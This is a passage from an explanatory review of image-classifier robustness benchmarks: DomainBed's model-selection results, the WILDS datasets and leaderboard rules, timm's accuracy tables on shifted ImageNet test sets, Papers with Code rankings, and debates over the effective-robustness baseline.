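| Colored MNIST | handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain |
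| Rotated MNIST | handwritten digits at six angles |
| PACS | photographs, art, cartoons and sketches |
| VLCS | photographs from four older datasets |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife photographs from different camera locations |
| DomainNet | photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles |

The 2020 version compared nine training algorithms. In the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared fourteen, which meant training 58,000 networks. The baseline is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimizes the average error. The specialised algorithms include:

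- CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features
- IRM (invariant risk minimization), which looks for features that allow the same final classifier to be the best one in every domain
- Group DRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger errors
- Mixup, which trains on blends of examples from different domains

DomainBed trains on all but one domain of a dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain. For every algorithm and test domain, it draws 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. It also splits each domain's images, using 80% for training and final evaluation and 20% for model selection. Except on the two MNIST datasets, every algorithm starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three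 times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and splits, so their margins of error include randomness from the hyperparameter search as well as from training.

They then selected from the 20 candidates in three ways:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains models with each training domain left out in turn and measures their accuracy on the missing domain. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the training domains.
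- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, picks the model with the highest accuracy on the small part of the test domain.

Training-domain validation assumes that the test data resemble the training data. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the training and test domains come from a larger population of domains. Because every choice relies on assumptions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

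*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, the paper that introduced DomainBed, does not regard test-domain validation as a valid way to benchmark. It includes the method to see how much accuracy better model selection might gain, and allows only one check on test-domain data per combination of hyperparameters, always using the last checkpoint. Without a limit, a researcher could in effect train on the test domain.

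### Ordinary training against the specialised methods

With training-domain validation, ordinary training averaged 81.9% over Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS and Office-Home. The best published results on the four datasets, each from whichever method held the record, averaged 81.6%. Ordinary training fell below the record only on PACS, where it reached 85.5% and a method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC in DomainBed, it scored 85.2%. Both RSC results came from ResNet-50s, so network size doesn't explain the 2.6-point difference.

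Network size explains much of ordinary training's advantage over some older results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ordinary training's average accuracy by 3.7 points, while altering the training images added 0.5. These averages evidently include the two MNIST datasets, which use a different, smaller network. Over the other five datasets, the larger network adds about 5 points, which is more than any specialised algorithm's average gain over ordinary training.

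The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets, in per cent, for ordinary training and four of the alternatives.

| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Mixup | 66.7 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

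Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beats ordinary training by more than one point under any selection method, and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. The first claim is slightly too strong, because CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. Nearly two thirds of that lead comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, where scores varied considerably between repetitions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ordinary training or CORAL.

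They also acknowledge two limits to the result. Many of the specialised algorithms add a penalty to ordinary training, and a search that sets the penalty close to zero effectively removes it. Similar scores therefore don't show that the penalties do nothing. A negative result also covers only the networks, datasets and search ranges tested, so a better implementation could still beat the baseline.

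### How the selection method changes the scores

The selection method can change the score of ordinary training by up to 5.5 points, while changing the algorithm usually has a much smaller effect. If a researcher tunes Group DRO on the test domain, gets 67.9%, and compares it with a published score of 66.6% for ordinary training tuned on the training domains, Group DRO appears 1.3 points better. When both use the same selection method, Group DRO scores 1.8, 0.5 or 0.8 points lower than ordinary training, depending on the method.

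The selection method has a large effect on only a few datasets. On Rotated MNIST, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, it changes ordinary training's score by less than a point. On Terra Incognita, the score is 46.1% with training-domain validation, 41.4% with leave-one-domain-out and 53.0% with test-domain validation. On Colored MNIST, the corresponding scores are 51.5%, 36.7% and 57.8%. Replacing training-domain validation with leave-one-domain-out lowers ordinary training's average score by 3.4 points, and Colored MNIST accounts for 2.1 of those points.

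Colored MNIST also shows why the choice is difficult. A digit's colour helps predict its label in the training domains, so a model that relies on colour does well on validation images from those domains but can fail when the colours change. IRM should help by ignoring such clues. It beats ordinary training by only 0.5 points with training-domain validation, but by 9.9 with test-domain validation. The 20 candidates evidently include IRM models that do better on the new colours, but training-domain validation doesn't select them.

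In the 2020 DomainBed results, IRM scored slightly higher overall than ordinary training under test-domain validation, at 69.2% against 68.9%. In the 2021 results, it trails by 1.8 points. About half of IRM's fall comes from DomainNet, where its accuracy dropped from 36.0% to 28.0%, with a standard error of 5.1 points. Some rankings can remain unstable even when the hyperparameter search is repeated three times.

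### The WILDS datasets and metrics

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether their own datasets were realistic. Someone who needs to classify cartoons, for instance, could simply label a few cartoons. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a better test, and WILDS provides one. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, worked with specialists in each field to adapt ten datasets, of which six consist of images:

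| Dataset | Task | Domains | Metric | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | identify animals | 323 camera traps | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | detect tumour tissue | 5 hospitals | average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | identify genetic treatments of cells | 51 experimental batches | average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| FMoW | classify land use from satellites | years and 5 world regions | worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
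| GlobalWheat | locate heads of wheat | 47 photography sessions | average accuracy per session | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| PovertyMap | estimate wealth from satellites | 23 countries, urban and rural | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The other four WILDS datasets cover molecules, online comments, product reviews and computer code. The results in the table are for ordinary training. WILDS fixes the training, validation and test sets for each dataset and supplies a default network, and its software package computes the metrics.

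The metrics reflect what users of each application need. About a third of the iWildCam2020 photographs contain no animal, and rare species matter most to conservationists. Macro F1 is the average of a score for each species, based on how many of its photographs the model finds and how often the model is right when it names that species. Models trained in the ordinary way have an average accuracy of 71.6% on the new cameras but a macro F1 of only 31.0, because average accuracy depends mostly on the common classes.

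For FMoW, the model trains on satellite images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 onwards. The reported score is the lowest accuracy in any region $r$:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_r A_r$$

One model in the paper classifies 55.3% of the images correctly in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its score is 32.8%. CivilComments, the dataset of online comments, uses a similar metric for comments that mention particular demographic groups. A model trained in the ordinary way classifies 92.2% of all comments correctly but scores only 56.0% on its worst group.

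The drops in the table come from two different comparisons. For iWildCam2020 and Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues compared accuracy on new data from the training domains with accuracy on the test domains, so part of the drop could come from harder test images. For the other four datasets, they added some test-domain data to the training set and measured the improvement on the remaining test data. This second comparison separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the images, but it requires enough labelled data from the test domains.

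Koh and colleagues also left out datasets on which the shift did little harm to performance. They found no substantial drops in identifying the types of object in BDD100K driving images when the weather, time or location changed. WILDS therefore measures how well methods cope with harmful shifts, but it can't be used to estimate how often real shifts are harmful.

### Rules for the WILDS leaderboard

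The main WILDS leaderboard ranks training algorithms. Entries should use the default networks and no data from outside WILDS, so that a better score comes from the algorithm. Unlike RobustBench, WILDS has a separate leaderboard for new architectures and models pre-trained on additional data.

WILDS entrants should choose hyperparameters and checkpoints on the supplied validation domains, and use the test domains only for the final evaluation. Compliance depends on trust, since the package lets researchers compute the test metrics themselves. Koh and colleagues also ask for scores on both the training and the test domains, because improving one often improves the other.

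Entrants must repeat training with at least three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Camelyon17 requires ten because its results vary so much. Camelyon17 also has two tracks. Entries on the general track must train from scratch and can't use methods designed for colour differences, such as randomly changing the colours of training images. The other track has neither restriction. iWildCam2020 entries may use MegaDetector, a public program that finds animals in photographs, but the leaderboard marks them separately because MegaDetector was trained on outside data.

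### Camelyon17 from training split to reported score

Pathologists stain tissue before examining it under a microscope, and the colours differ between hospitals. Camelyon17 tests whether a network trained on lymph node slides from some hospitals can find breast cancer that has spread to the nodes when the slides come from another hospital. Koh and colleagues cut 50 annotated slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as tumour if any tumour tissue appears in its central 32 by 32 pixels. They kept equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

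| Set | Patches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 slides from three hospitals |
| Validation, same hospitals | 33,560 | the same 30 slides |
| Validation, new hospital | 34,904 | 10 slides from a fourth hospital |
| Test | 85,054 | 10 slides from a fifth hospital |

They chose the fifth hospital for the test because its slides looked the most different.

The default model is a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch for five passes through the training data. Koh and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three learning rates and three strengths of regularization (a penalty on large weights), and selected the one that performed best on images from the fourth hospital. They also used those images to decide which checkpoint to keep. They trained the selected configuration with ten seeds and tested each network on images from the fifth hospital.

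Average accuracy was 93.2% on validation patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth. The last figure is the one to report. Its standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 points, so the standard error of the ten-seed average is

$$\frac{6.4}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}.$$

With three seeds it would be about 3.7. The variation also lets dishonest or careless selection inflate results considerably. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten seeds will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a score of roughly 80%. A researcher who picked the best seed on the test hospital could therefore report a ten-point improvement without changing the method.

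Koh and colleagues tested whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least half of the 22.9-point drop therefore seems to come from the shift between hospitals, and one slide probably isn't enough to remove all of that shift's effect.

The specialised algorithms had these results:

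| Algorithm | Fourth hospital (validation) | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 85.5% | 68.4% |

Someone who chose an algorithm by its accuracy on the fourth hospital would have picked CORAL or IRM and lost 6 to 11 points on the fifth. The selection rule keeps the test data out of the choice, but accuracy on one validation hospital poorly predicts accuracy on another hospital. Accuracy on a single test hospital is also a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere, and Koh and colleagues warn developers against fitting their methods to that hospital.

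The specialised algorithms clearly beat ordinary training on only one of the ten WILDS datasets, CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. This agrees with DomainBed's results, but the WILDS comparison is less even. DomainBed retunes every hyperparameter for each algorithm, whereas on iWildCam2020 the specialised algorithms reused most of the settings from ordinary training. Koh and colleagues also suspected that a flaw in the usual way of estimating IRM's penalty contributed to its especially poor result on iWildCam2020.

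### The disagreement over validation data

On DomainBed, selecting models using validation images from the training domains gave better results than using a left-out domain. Koh and colleagues found that on WILDS, separate validation domains worked as well as validation images from the training domains, or better. They suggest that the difference may come from the number and variety of domains, or from details of the two procedures.

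Both explanations are plausible. iWildCam2020 randomly assigns 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing, so the validation cameras are a fair guide to new ones. PACS has only four domains. If sketches are the test domain and cartoons are held out for validation, the model trains only on photographs and art, and its accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to its accuracy on sketches. Leave-one-domain-out validation also chooses hyperparameters using models trained on fewer domains than the final model, whereas WILDS validates the same model it tests. The two findings can both be right, and a researcher with many similar domains has a better reason to set some aside for validation than one with four very different domains.

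DomainBed's use of networks pretrained on ImageNet creates another difficulty. When photographs are the held-out domain in PACS, the network has already been trained on more than a million photographs, although not with the PACS labels. Ordinary training reaches 97.2% accuracy on held-out photographs and 79.3% on held-out sketches. Pretraining may explain part of this gap, so the photograph score is weak evidence of generalization to an unseen domain. Camelyon17's general track avoids this problem by requiring networks to be trained from scratch.

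### Unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0

Hospitals and conservationists often have many more images than they have time to label. For WILDS 2.0, Sagawa, Koh and Lee added unlabelled data to the benchmark without changing the labelled training, validation and test sets or the metrics. Researchers can therefore compare results obtained with the unlabelled data to earlier results.

The original Camelyon17 collection had 1,000 slides, and only the 50 in WILDS had tumour annotations. The other 950 come from the same five hospitals, including the test hospital. A method that trains on unlabelled slides from the test hospital can learn that hospital's staining colours in advance. This is domain adaptation, and the method's score should not appear beside the score of a method that has never seen that hospital.

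Sagawa and colleagues tested methods that make features similar across domains, methods that train on a model's own predictions, and methods that first learn from images without labels. They report that these methods had limited success on WILDS. Further pre-training on unlabelled text didn't help on the text datasets either, although it had helped in earlier work. They suggested that better hyperparameter tuning might improve results, so model selection remained a problem even with the additional unlabelled data.

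### Use and upkeep

DomainBed became a common standard for research on domain generalization. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, credits it with unifying the hyperparameter search, model selection, network, data splits and image alterations, which had differed between papers. DomainBed's SourceForge page lists more than 25 algorithms and includes parts of WILDS among its datasets. Researchers add algorithms and results by proposing changes to the code, so DomainBed works more like the ImageNet testbed than a leaderboard with an entry form. As of an October 2024 check, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the code as 26 July 2024.

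It is unclear whether anyone still processes new entries to the WILDS leaderboard. In July 2026 the WILDS website still described the project as under active development and invited people to contribute datasets. But when Ecosyste.ms checked the code in April 2025, the last change dated from 26 January 2024 and 14 issues were unresolved. Researchers who want a listed score should therefore ask the maintainers first.

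## Robustness tables published by model libraries and paper indexes

DomainBed and WILDS compare ways of training a classifier. People who only want to use a classifier can download a trained one from a model library, and some libraries publish robustness scores with their models. The main example is timm (PyTorch Image Models), which Ross Wightman created and maintains. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, hosts timm's documentation and model files.

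The scores in timm's tables all come from one script. Paper indexes such as Papers with Code collected scores from publications, so differences in procedure between research groups affected their rankings.

### What timm measures

timm's validation script computes a model's top-1 and top-5 accuracy on a folder of labelled images. The basic command in Hugging Face's *timm documentation* needs only the folder, the model's name and an option that loads the pretrained weights. Wightman runs the script on the timm models that have pretrained weights and an ImageNet-1k head, meaning a final layer that scores the usual 1,000 classes. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the guide to the published tables, covers the ImageNet validation set and five other sets of images or labels:

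| Table | Images | What differs from the validation set | Reference for the accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | nothing | none |
| ImageNet-Real | the same 50,000 | the labels | all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | 10,000 | newly collected photographs | all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | sketches and doodles | all 1,000 classes |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified | the same 200 classes |
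| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | cartoons, toys and other renditions | the same 200 classes |

ImageNet-Real is the ordinary ImageNet validation set with new labels that correct mistakes in the original ones, so it involves no distribution shift. A difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet-Real and on the original set reflects only the change in labels.

All the real shifts in the tables are natural, so someone looking for noise or fog has to go elsewhere, for example to RobustBench. *Re-ran batch validation on all models across all sets*, an update to the tables and their guide, includes a note about possibly adding a reduced version of ImageNet-C, because the original has 3.75 million images and is tied to one image size. A network that takes larger images would need enlarged copies.

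### How to read a row

Hugging Face's *timm Top-20 ImageNet-1k Models* lists the standard accuracy of EVA-02 Large, a transformer. Its row has five columns:

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| model | eva02_large_patch14_448.mim_m38m_ft_in22k_in1k | name of the architecture and weights |
| top1 | 90.054 | top-1 accuracy in per cent |
| top5 | 99.042 | top-5 accuracy in per cent |
| param_count | 305.08 | millions of parameters (trained weights) |
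| img_size | 448 | width of the input image in pixels |

The part of the name before the full stop identifies the architecture, and the part after it identifies the weights. This network's developers first trained it to fill in hidden parts of 38 million images, then fine-tuned it on the larger ImageNet collection and finally on the usual 1,000 classes.

A top-1 accuracy of 90.054% means that the network classified 45,027 of the 50,000 images correctly. For 49,521 images, the correct label was among the five it scored highest. The full tables also list the top-1 and top-5 error rates, here 9.946% and 0.958%. The top-1 accuracy is exact for these images, but as an estimate of accuracy on new images from the same distribution, it has a margin of error of about 0.26 percentage points.

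The tables for the other test sets add three columns, named top1_diff, top5_diff and rank_diff. The first two are simple subtractions:

$$\text{top1\_diff} = \mathrm{top1}_{\text{test set}} - \mathrm{top1}_{\text{clean}}$$

For ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the clean score is the model's accuracy on the whole validation set. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, Wightman runs each model again on only the validation images from that test set's 200 classes, and publishes these "clean" runs as separate tables. Taori and colleagues use the same class-matched evaluation. Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, would have a top1_diff of −56.0 on ImageNet-R.

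The rank_diff column shows how a model's rank changes from the clean images to the test set. A model that is 40th on the clean images and 25th on the test set has moved up 15 places. Rank differences are harder to interpret than accuracy differences because a tenth of a point can move a model several places when many models have nearly equal scores. Adding models to the library can also change a model's rank_diff even if its own scores stay the same.

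The tables list the pairs of standard and shifted accuracy that a researcher needs to fit a baseline and calculate effective robustness, but they have no column for effective robustness itself. Unlike the ImageNet testbed, they don't include scores for individual classes.

Rerunning the script does not automatically reproduce the published numbers. One user unzipped ImageNet-A, ran the script on the unmodified folders, and got an accuracy of 0.16% (12 images correct) for DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer. The published table had 7.213% (541 images). ImageNet-A has only 200 class folders, so the evaluator has to map them to the right 200 of the network's 1,000 outputs. Without that mapping, the script compared predictions with the wrong labels, and the score was close to random guessing. The script also has an option to restrict predictions to a list of valid classes.

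### What each model keeps for itself

The script uses the same images, labels and metrics for every model, but the preprocessing depends on the model. Each model's configuration specifies an image size $s$, a crop fraction $c$, an interpolation rule and the values for normalizing colours. For an ordinary centre crop, the script resizes the shorter side of the photograph to $s/c$ pixels and cuts out the central $s$ by $s$ pixels. The network therefore receives a fraction $c^2$ of the area of the photograph's largest central square.

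| Configuration | Image size | Crop fraction | Shorter side after resizing | Share of the central square used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional ResNet-50 | 224 | 0.875 | 256 | 77% |
| One version of ResNet50-D | 288 | 0.95 | 303 | 90% |
| EVA-02 Large | 448 | 1.0 | 448 | 100% |

The EVA-02 settings come from a configuration file on Hugging Face for a version fine-tuned only on the 1,000-class dataset. ResNet50-D is a slightly modified ResNet-50.

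Image size alone can change the order of two models. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2025) includes standard accuracies for several sets of weights that Wightman tested at two sizes:

| Weights | Smaller size | Top-1 accuracy | Larger size | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-D | 224 | 80.952% | 288 | 81.838% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 240 | 80.406% | 288 | 81.440% |
| MobileNet-V1 (1.25) | 224 | 76.924% | 256 | 77.600% |
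| MobileNetV4 Hybrid Medium | 256 | 81.446% | 320 | 82.492% |

EfficientNet-B1 at 288 pixels beats ResNet50-D at 224 by about 0.5 points. When both use 288-pixel images, ResNet50-D leads by 0.4. The larger size requires more computation, so which comparison is fair depends on whether the user is limited by image size or computing time.

The same architecture can also have very different weights. The ordinary ResNet-50 in robustness papers has a standard accuracy of about 76.1%, while one Wightman trained reaches 79.038% at the same 224 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Results*. If a paper compares a new robust ResNet-50 with the older weights, some of the apparent gain could come from a better ordinary training recipe.

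The timm tables suit someone choosing a model to download, because they show each model's accuracy with its recommended settings, which that person will probably use. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method improves robustness needs two models that differ only in that method, but most pairs of rows differ in architecture, training data, training recipe and image size all at once. The accompanying metadata files record the pretraining dataset and general technique. Wightman would like to add how developers altered their training images, but expects this information to be hard to find consistently.

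### The average on timm's leaderboard

In August 2024 Wightman started a web page that ranks the models in these tables, as the commit history on Hugging Face (2024) shows. By default the page sorts by average top-1 accuracy and plots this average against the number of images a model can process per second on a particular graphics card. The code on Hugging Face leaves ImageNet-A out of the average, so the formula is

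$$\text{average} = \frac{a_{\text{ImageNet}} + a_{\text{Real}} + a_{\text{V2}} + a_{\text{Sketch}} + a_{\text{R}}}{5}$$

Two of the five terms come from the same unshifted photographs, and a third comes from ImageNetV2, whose images were chosen to resemble them. The average therefore measures general accuracy, with some weight on sketches and renditions, so a model could rank high without being especially robust.

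Missing results can distort it further. The code combines rows from the six tables only if the model name, image size, crop fraction and interpolation rule all match, so evaluations of the same weights at different image sizes stay separate. But if a model has no matching row in one of the tables, the code averages whatever scores remain. Suppose a model scores 85, 89, 75, 50 and 60% on the five tests, in the order of the formula. Its average is 71.8%. If the 50% for ImageNet-Sketch were missing, the average would be 77.25%, and the model would rise in the ranking because its lowest score was left out.

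The page removes the accuracy-difference and rank-difference columns before displaying the results. Its menus let users sort and plot by the averages or by standard ImageNet accuracy, but not by accuracy on individual shifted test sets. To plot ImageNet-R accuracy against standard ImageNet accuracy, for example, users have to download the original tables.

### Rechecking the results in October 2025

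On 31 October 2025 Wightman updated the tables for ImageNet and the shifted test sets. He added a few new models and checked that the results were correct across several versions of timm and PyTorch. A software update can change a model's predictions even if its weights stay the same, as the RobustBench maintainers had found.

The change log in *PyTorch Image Models* (2026) includes several later fixes of this kind. According to a September 2026 entry, corrections to how some transformers encode positions in an image can change their outputs at low numerical precision. An October entry lists a fix for some models in the Swin family whose outputs changed when a user "resized" them to the size they already had. Neither fix necessarily affects a published score, but checking would require running the evaluation again.

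The log runs to release 1.0.31, dated 3 November 2026, and lists no update to the accuracy tables after October 2025. Wightman added new speed measurements in January 2026, left Hugging Face by March, and has continued to release new versions. He has also added many models since the last accuracy update, so a recent model may not have a row, and readers may have to run the script themselves.

### Google's study and its robustness library

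timm can test only models that run in timm. Google's robustness_metrics library takes a more general approach. The user supplies a function that turns images into class probabilities, and the library handles the datasets and metrics, so the model can come from any software framework. Besides accuracy, it can measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

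The library accompanied *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), in which Djolonga, Yung and colleagues compared 40 models to find out how robustness relates to transfer, the ability to adapt to a new task from a few training examples. They also examined the effects of the amount of training data, model size and preprocessing.

Djolonga and colleagues found that larger training sets and larger models both significantly improved robustness. This partly agrees with Taori and colleagues' conclusion that most interventions were disappointing, with more training data the main exception. But larger models and training sets also tend to raise standard accuracy, so they can improve accuracy on shifted images with little or no gain in effective robustness. The two studies' findings about scale are therefore closer than their wording suggests.

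They found that simple preprocessing changes, such as a different image resolution, could greatly reduce some robustness problems. A low score under distribution shift in a table like timm's may therefore reflect the image size used in testing as much as the network's weights. timm lists the image size beside each result, which makes this visible, although most models appear at only one or two sizes.

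Image size matters partly because it changes how large an object appears to the network. Researchers can't isolate this effect with existing photographs, because those with small objects also tend to have more background and clutter. Djolonga and colleagues therefore built SI-Score, a synthetic test set that varies one factor at a time, such as the object's size or position. If a model fails only on small objects, researchers can then investigate how it handles object size.

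### Scripts for image-text models

OpenCLIP, an open-source project for training and running models like OpenAI's CLIP, and CLIP Benchmark, a separate evaluation tool, carried the ImageNet test sets over to models trained on images with accompanying text. These models don't need an ImageNet head. One network converts the picture into a list of numbers $u$, and another does the same for a sentence about each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", which gives $t_k$ for class $k$. The predicted class is the one whose sentence fits the picture best:

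$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \frac{u \cdot t_k}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. Evaluators commonly write several sentences for each class and average the resulting $t_k$.

With this method, unlike with ordinary classifiers, the wording of the class names and sentences can change the score even when the weights and images are identical. "Crane", for example, could be a bird or a machine. Two evaluations of the same model are comparable only if they use the same text, so a shared script is at least as useful here as for ordinary classifiers. CLIP Benchmark supplies class names and sentence templates along with the datasets, and runs lists of models on test sets that include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. OpenCLIP can test a model on ImageNet and ImageNetV2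 while it is still training, and publishes results for its pretrained models.

OpenCLIP and timm share some image networks, so their scores are easy to confuse. timm has a version of SigLIP, an image-text model from Google, that has an ordinary 1,000-class head and reaches a standard accuracy of 89.42% after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. A zero-shot score for the same image network measures its performance together with its text half, without any fine-tuning on ImageNet. This difference is important in the dispute over whether CLIP is unusually robust.

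### What Papers with Code ranked together

Papers with Code began in 2018 and later belonged to Meta. Each of its leaderboards covered one combination of task, dataset and metric, and linked each score to a paper and, where possible, its code. Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards in an older post cited by Coursera.

No script stood behind those leaderboards. An entry could be listed on the strength of a number in a paper, and the site's code links gave readers a way to check it, but nobody had to rerun the model. An archived ImageNet-A ranking on OpenCodePapers shows how much this mixed together. Its roughly 40 entries include:

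- an average of the weights of several fine-tuned versions of BASIC, at the top with 94.17%
- a fine-tuned CLIP model that takes 336-pixel images, with 81.5%
- SEER, which learned from uncurated images without labels, with 52.7%
- an image generator used as a classifier, with 30.2%
- the ordinary ResNet-50 that helped to select the test images, with 0%

Two network designs from the same paper, CAFormer-B36 and ConvFormer-B36, each appear four times:

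| Training and image size | CAFormer-B36 | ConvFormer-B36 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, default size | 48.5% | 40.1% |
| ImageNet-1k, 384 pixels | 61.9% | 55.3% |
| Larger ImageNet, default size | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Larger ImageNet, 384 pixels | 79.5% | 73.5% |

Under matching conditions, CAFormer leads ConvFormer by 6 to 8.4 points. Raising the image size to 384 pixels adds 10 to 15 points, and pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection adds 18 to 23. Both changes matter more than the choice between the two designs, so ConvFormer at 384 pixels ranks above CAFormer at the default size. The entries label these conditions, so a careful reader can sort them out, but most other models in the list have no matching entry.

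The ordinary ResNet-50's 0% is also a misleading baseline, because the filter that produced ImageNet-A removed the images that network classified correctly. Another ResNet-50, trained for 300 passes through the data, scores 4.2%, while Mixup scores 6.6% and CutMix 7.3%. CutMix's gain is 3.1 points over the 300-pass network, compared with 7.3 over the ordinary one.

The ranking also credits the Mixup score to the paper that introduced Mixup in 2017, two years before ImageNet-A existed. Someone must have measured the score later, but the entry doesn't name them. Scores on Papers with Code were therefore not always strictly self-reported, and in some cases it is unclear who reported them.

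An ImageNet-C ranking on HyperAI also lacks top-1 accuracy, its only metric, for several models, including both CAFormer-B36 entries and a large masked autoencoder. Their papers may have reported mean corruption error (mCE) instead. The ranking lists a ResNet-50 with a modified first layer and special training at 69.4%, above FAN-L-Hybrid, a modern transformer-based network, at 67.7%. The best ResNet-50 in RobustBench's model zoo has 53.28%. The 16-point difference seems at least as likely to come from a different test procedure or a number copied from the wrong column as from a real improvement.

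Collecting published numbers, unlike rerunning models, can cover models whose weights are not public. Google never released BASIC, which has the highest ImageNet-A score on the list, so neither timm nor any other outside project can test it. For public models, the rerun tables are better evidence. A paper index is useful for finding candidates to run through the same script.

### The closure of Papers with Code

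Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* gives the date as 24 or 25 July, and on 26 July users noticed that the site's address redirected to GitHub, apparently without prior announcement. The address later led to Hugging Face's Trending Papers, a feed of popular papers that did not replace the leaderboards. The data remain public, and sites such as OpenCodePapers display copies of the old rankings.

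The newest paper in the archived copy of the ImageNet-A ranking dates from January 2024, a year and a half before the closure, so the top-ranked model may not have been the best even in 2025.

In mid-2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced that he was reviving the site. He uses AI agents to extract results from papers and build the leaderboards, and checks the results himself. At that point he had covered only prominent papers he knew had leading results. His check can catch numbers the agents misread, but two correctly copied scores can still come from different image sizes, training data or lists of permitted answers.

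## Disputes over the effective robustness baseline (2021–2026)

timm and RobustBench publish standard and shifted accuracy but not effective robustness. To calculate it, a researcher has to choose a reference test set for standard accuracy and a group of ordinary models for the baseline fit. Taori and colleagues used ImageNet and models trained on it. That choice became harder to defend from 2021, when researchers began comparing models trained on very different data.

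### The case for controlling for standard accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to improve accuracy on shifted images. A better architecture raises standard accuracy, and shifted accuracy usually rises with it. A robustness method might also narrow the gap between the two. They count both as progress, but argue that researchers who claim a separate gain in robustness should show that their model lies above the line relating the two accuracies in ordinary models. They ask researchers to report both accuracies and plot the new model among existing ones.

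The argument depends on how widely the line holds, and Taori and colleagues had tested only ImageNet classifiers. Miller and colleagues extended the evidence to more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The models included older and weaker methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training images). They plotted accuracy on the probit scale, which works much like the logit scale and replaces an accuracy $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

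| Training data | Shifted test set | Source of the shift | Models | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | new images, similar procedure | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | new images, similar procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | another benchmark | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
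| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C brightness | synthetic brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | new images, similar procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | altered renderings | lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW | later satellite images | years and regions | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | new cameras | camera location | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | new cameras | camera location | 63 | 0.536 |

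On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the same line as deep networks. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the number of training images moves a model along the line, even when it trains on only 1% of CIFAR-10. This supports using a baseline, because it means ordinary tuning rarely produces effective robustness by accident.

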